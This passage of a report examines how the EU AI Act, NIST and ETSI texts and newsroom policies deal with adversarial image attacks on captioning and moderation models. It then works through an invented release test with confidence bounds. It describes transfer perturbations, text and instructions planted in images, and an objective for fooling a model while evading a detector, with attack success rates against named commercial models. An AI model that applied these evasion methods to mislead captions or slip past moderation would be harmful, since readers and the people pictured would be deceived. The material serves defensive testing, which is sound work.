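The EU's AI Act requires protection against adversarial examples only in systems it classes as high-risk, and most newsroom tools aren't among them. Letting an agent publish strangers' pictures without an editor is much riskier, but it probably wouldn't change the tool's legal class. Neither the Act nor the main security standards set a minimum score under attack, so a newsroom has to write its own release test.

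### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to certain attacks. The European Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 15*, lists among them "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", such as adversarial examples and model evasion. A transfer attack on a photograph clearly fits this description.

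The EU AI Act treats adversarial attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both attacks and faults, so a vendor who says a product meets the Act's robustness requirement may mean only that it copes with faults. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. try to relate the legal terms to those used in research. They conclude that the robustness and cybersecurity requirements both demand resilience against disruptions to performance, and find shortcomings in the provisions.

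Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, which is the most obvious gap for a buyer. The best adversarially trained model described earlier keeps a little under half of its captioning score at 8/255, and the article sets no threshold that an inspector could use to decide whether that is enough. It leaves measurement to benchmarks whose development the Commission is supposed to encourage.

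A provider can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general. This works only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers the same requirements. A buyer should therefore ask whether the assessment behind that declaration included any adversarial images.

### Newsroom tools and the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, in eight areas that include education, law enforcement and elections. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* has no entry for news, captions, archives, transcription or the moderation of readers' pictures. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and whether a system falls under it depends on the system's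 intended purpose.

Some newsroom tools come close to a listed use:

- **Face recognition.** The list includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. A tool that matches faces in footage to a database of politicians may well fit this definition.
- **Emotion tags.** A tool sold to sort archive photographs by the emotions on people's faces could count as emotion recognition, which is also on the list.
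- **Election coverage.** The list covers systems intended to influence a vote. A caption tool isn't intended for that, even if an attacker uses it to spread a false claim about a candidate.

The draft guidelines add that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. A provider therefore can't take a face-recognition tool out of the high-risk class just by adding an editor, and removing the editor from an ordinary caption tool doesn't make it high-risk. This means a system's legal class may not match its actual danger, because an editor's check greatly affects how much harm a false caption can do.

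A newsroom also needs to know whether it is a provider or a deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines both terms. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. A publisher that builds a face-recognition tool on a rented model could therefore become the provider and take on the Article 15 duties itself.

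Among the other services in this report, a cancer-imaging model can be high-risk as part of a regulated medical device. EU rules for machinery, which cover many robots, are to receive their own version of the AI requirements. Shopping agents, which a seller's altered photo can mislead, aren't on the list of high-risk uses.

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It cites late technical standards as one reason. Most systems already in service on those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a publisher that installs a face-recognition tool in November 2027 could run it for years without having to meet Article 15.

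### What model developers have to test and disclose

Since August 2025, *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce such risks. These risks come from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread widely, for example by affecting public health or society as a whole.

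"Adversarial testing" has a broader meaning here than in the rest of this report. A developer could meet the requirement by having experts try to obtain dangerous information from the model, without perturbing any images. One could argue that a weakness in image reading is systemic when thousands of services rent the same model. The article doesn't settle this, and it doesn't require the developer to share its test results with newsrooms.

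OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model and some of its safety tests. Buyers need to check what each test measured, because tests that use jailbreaks, or instructions written on a web page or in a screenshot, don't measure how often a faint perturbation to a picture makes the model misdescribe it to an honest user.

A useful disclosure would state the attack used, the perturbation budget, the number of images, the exact model version, the definition of success and whether the attacker knew about the defences. If the disclosure lacks these details, the buyer can rely only on outside tests. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the best attack succeeded on between 56% and 81% of image pairs on the five newest commercial models tested.

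### Security standards and government guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, in 2025. It classifies attacks by their goal, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. Adversarial examples are classed as evasion attacks. These terms are useful in contracts because "white-box evasion attack" is much harder to misunderstand than "robust against hackers", but the taxonomy does not set a required score.

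The European standards body ETSI developed its baseline for AI security, TS 104 223 (2025), from a voluntary UK government code of practice. In it, ETSI asks developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks and to test the systems' security before release. It also treats a major update as a new version that needs new tests. Like NIST, ETSI does not set a pass mark.

The UK government's *AI Insights*, last updated in March 2026, warns that attackers can put instructions in images attached to emails, hoping that the part of the system that processes images is less well defended. It advises against defences that depend on secrecy, and notes that tests and safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version or vendor to another.

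| Text | Names adversarial examples | Sets a pass mark | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | No | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No, only "adversarial testing" | No | Developers of models with systemic risk, since August 2025 |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes | No | Nobody, it is voluntary |
| ETSI and UK baseline | Adversarial attacks in general | No | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
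| *AI Insights* | No, but it covers instructions in images | No | Nobody, it is guidance |

One reasonable argument for leaving a number out of the law is that a fixed test would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to pass it. Against some commercial models, older attacks succeeded on less than 1% of images, while newer ones succeed on most. Those vulnerable models would now be certified under a law that used the older attacks as its test. The law could still require providers to publish their robust scores with the attacks used, which would at least let buyers compare them.

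### What newsrooms' own rules cover

The 20 people interviewed for the Reuters Institute described three kinds of governance. In some newsrooms, journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without any formal policy. Others have a committee, written principles and a requirement for human review. A few larger organisations, including the BBC, the Finnish broadcaster YLE and Czech Television, have set up dedicated responsible-AI roles or teams. The same article cites a survey of 448 newsrooms, 57% of which had no AI representation.

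These arrangements deal mainly with values, editorial responsibility, bias and the quality of AI-written text. None of the practices in the article involves testing a model with altered pictures. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television wants practical ways for journalists to protect themselves against synthetic media and other manipulation, which she thinks receives too little attention.

Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, has the closest thing to a release test. It negotiated regular automated testing with the company that built its chatbot, and its staff evaluate the chatbot every two weeks. The chatbot answers questions using selected sources, so these tests don't cover images, but a newsroom could ask a captioning vendor for the same arrangement.

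The AI Act also gives publishers a reason to keep an editor. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required them to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The exception does not depend on how good the review is. Macurova Krizova doubts that it will work well in practice, because reviewers can so easily skip the sources and accept an almost finished piece.

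Experiments give some reason to doubt that editors will catch an AI's mistakes. In three studies with 1,372 participants, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School found that people adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and that participants also became more confident. The participants weren't editors checking photographs, but the result is a good reason to measure an editor's catch rate instead of assuming it is high.

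### A release assessment for photo captions

Suppose a regional news site receives 400 pictures a day from readers and freelancers. It wants to use a rented commercial model to draft captions for an editor to approve. The results below are invented, but the steps would be the same for a real tool.

The site first writes a threat model, which states whom it is defending against. The attacker is the sender of an image, who controls the image and the accompanying message and can guess which model the site uses. The sender doesn't have the model's weights, but can compute attacks on open models. The most serious outcome is a false caption about a real person or event in a published story. The assessment leaves out genuine pictures with a false date or place, because the tool cannot determine where a picture was taken. The verification desk remains responsible for checking those pictures.

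The site's attack set needs at least one recent transfer attack, at 8/255 and 16/255, in both targeted and untargeted versions. It also needs visible patches, false labels in the picture and written instructions to the model. If the vendor uses an open encoder, the site should add a white-box attack on it. Older attacks can stay as a check that the test works, but they can't be the whole set.

The attacks also have to take account of the site's own defences. Villani and colleagues express this for a classifier with a detector as

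$$\min_{x'} \; L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; R(x') \le 0.$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one, and $L$ falls as the model moves from the correct answer $y$ to a wrong one. The detector raises an alarm when its score $R$ is above zero. Under the last condition, the attacker must look for an image that fools the model without triggering the detector. For the caption tool, the testers would replace $L$ with the loss on a false caption and compute it on pictures that have already passed through the site's resizing and filters.

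**Clean and robust performance.** The site draws 1,200 pictures at random from last year's submissions and divides them into four groups of 300. It leaves one group unaltered and attacks the other three. All the pictures go through the full process, including an editor who doesn't know which ones are altered, and a colleague holds them back from publication. A caption counts as false if it gets a person, place, number or action wrong.

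The site sets its limit before the test. The results must show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 3% of captions in any group are still false after the editor's check.

| Group of 300 pictures | False captions from the model | Still false after the editor's check | 95% upper limit on that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Perturbation at 16/255 | 165 | 12 | 6.4% |
| Text added to the picture | 60 | 9 | 5.2% |
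| Visible patch | 45 | 0 | 1.0% |

The tool passes the test on unaltered pictures and patches but fails on the other two groups. The editors did well against the perturbations and caught 153 of 165 false captions, but to meet the limit they could have missed only three, a catch rate of 98%. Improving the model or filter might therefore be a more realistic way to pass than asking tired editors to be more careful.

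A site should also compare the model's results on attacked pictures with its results on unaltered ones, because otherwise it might blame an attack for mistakes that the model makes anyway. Editors should rate how useful the captions for the unaltered pictures are, because a model could pass the robustness test by writing vague captions.

Given these results, the tool may draft captions for pictures from staff and agencies. It may not caption pictures from unknown senders until it passes a new test. It may save a draft without approval, but may not publish one, change a published caption or send alt text to readers. Alt text needs the same approval as a visible caption.

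**Monitoring.** Each month, the site adds some attacked pictures to the editors' queue and removes any false captions the editors miss. If the catch rate falls clearly below its level in the release test, the site gives each editor fewer captions to review. The site also looks for patterns across many captions. Kasper Lindskow of the Danish publisher JP/Politikens recommended this kind of check to the Reuters Institute, in addition to human review of single outputs.

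If the service fails or somebody discovers an attack, editors write the captions themselves. At two minutes each, 400 captions a day would take more than 13 hours, so the site has to decide beforehand to caption only the pictures it is about to publish. Switching to another company's model would be faster, but an attack that works on one commercial model often works on another. The site should practise the switch to manual captions once before release.

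**Re-testing.** The system needs a new test whenever the model version, the prompt, the filter or the way the site resizes pictures changes. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available until the test is finished. On one consumer graphics card, the two transfer attacks whose speed was given earlier would take about 7 and 24 hours for 300 pictures. Checking 1,200 captions at two minutes each takes 40 hours of people's time, which is longer than both attacks combined. For a small update, it may be reasonable to run a shorter test first and the full one only if the results have changed.

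### What zero successes in 300 trials prove

No attacked caption in the patch group got past both the model and the editor. This doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 300 trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

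If none of 300 trials succeeds, the site can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success. A single success in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Test attempts can easily fail to be independent. If the testers attack 30 photographs ten times each, and the ten attempts on a photograph nearly always have the same result, the 300 attempts provide little more information than 30 would, and the limit is close to 9.5%. Using 300 different photographs avoids most of this problem. Several editors should share the review, because one unusually careful editor could make the whole process look safer than it is.

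The more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Against Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, an older attack succeeded on only 0.2% of image pairs, while a newer attack succeeded on 82.2% of the same pairs. A buyer who ran 300 trials of the older attack would have had a 55% chance of seeing no successes. They could then have reported a success rate below 1% without making any arithmetic error.

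A bound on the average is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can choose the photograph. If an attack works on 1% of photographs and the attacker has 500 suitable ones, there is a 99% chance that it works on at least one. The attacker still has to find out which, but may be able to if they can use the same commercial model and copy the site's settings. A newsroom would need a certificate to make a claim about every possible attack within a given budget, and nobody can yet provide one for free-form captions.

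### Strict requirements or simpler threats first

The case for strict requirements is that the attacks work, require few resources to prepare and may leave no trace. Many newsrooms rent the same few models, so one successful method could be used against all of them. The law won't force vendors to protect ordinary newsroom tools against these attacks. Buyers who insist on robustness scores would give developers a reason to measure and publish them. A newsroom has more influence before it signs a contract than after it has rebuilt its workflow around a model.

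No perturbation attack on a news system has been confirmed, while old photographs with false captions are common. News assistants also make serious mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. A newsroom without anyone responsible for AI would probably gain more from a second person on the verification desk than from a collection of adversarial images.

The disagreement depends on how common perturbation attacks are, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the site publishes 5,000 pictures from strangers a year, and its present checks miss a false date or place in 20 of them. If an additional verifier caught half of these, it would prevent ten false stories. In the invented release test, 12 of 300 perturbed pictures, or 4%, still had a false caption after the editor's check. At that rate, even a perfect defence against perturbations would prevent ten false captions only if the site published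 250 perturbed pictures a year, or one in every 20. No evidence suggests that such attacks are nearly that common.

Where no editor checks the output, as with automatic moderation or an agent that publishes by itself, a newsroom should require the perturbation tests before release. In the moderation test by Nie and colleagues, nearly every attacked picture got past Claude Opus 4.8, and people who want to post banned images have a reason to try such attacks.

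A newsroom using a caption tool with an attentive editor should first spend money on checking where pictures come from and how often the model gets ordinary ones wrong. It should next test attacks that put text in the picture, since these need hardly any skill. A small newsroom could then share the cost of perturbation tests with others that rent the same model, since they don't all need to compute the same attacks. Each would still have to test its own filters and editors.
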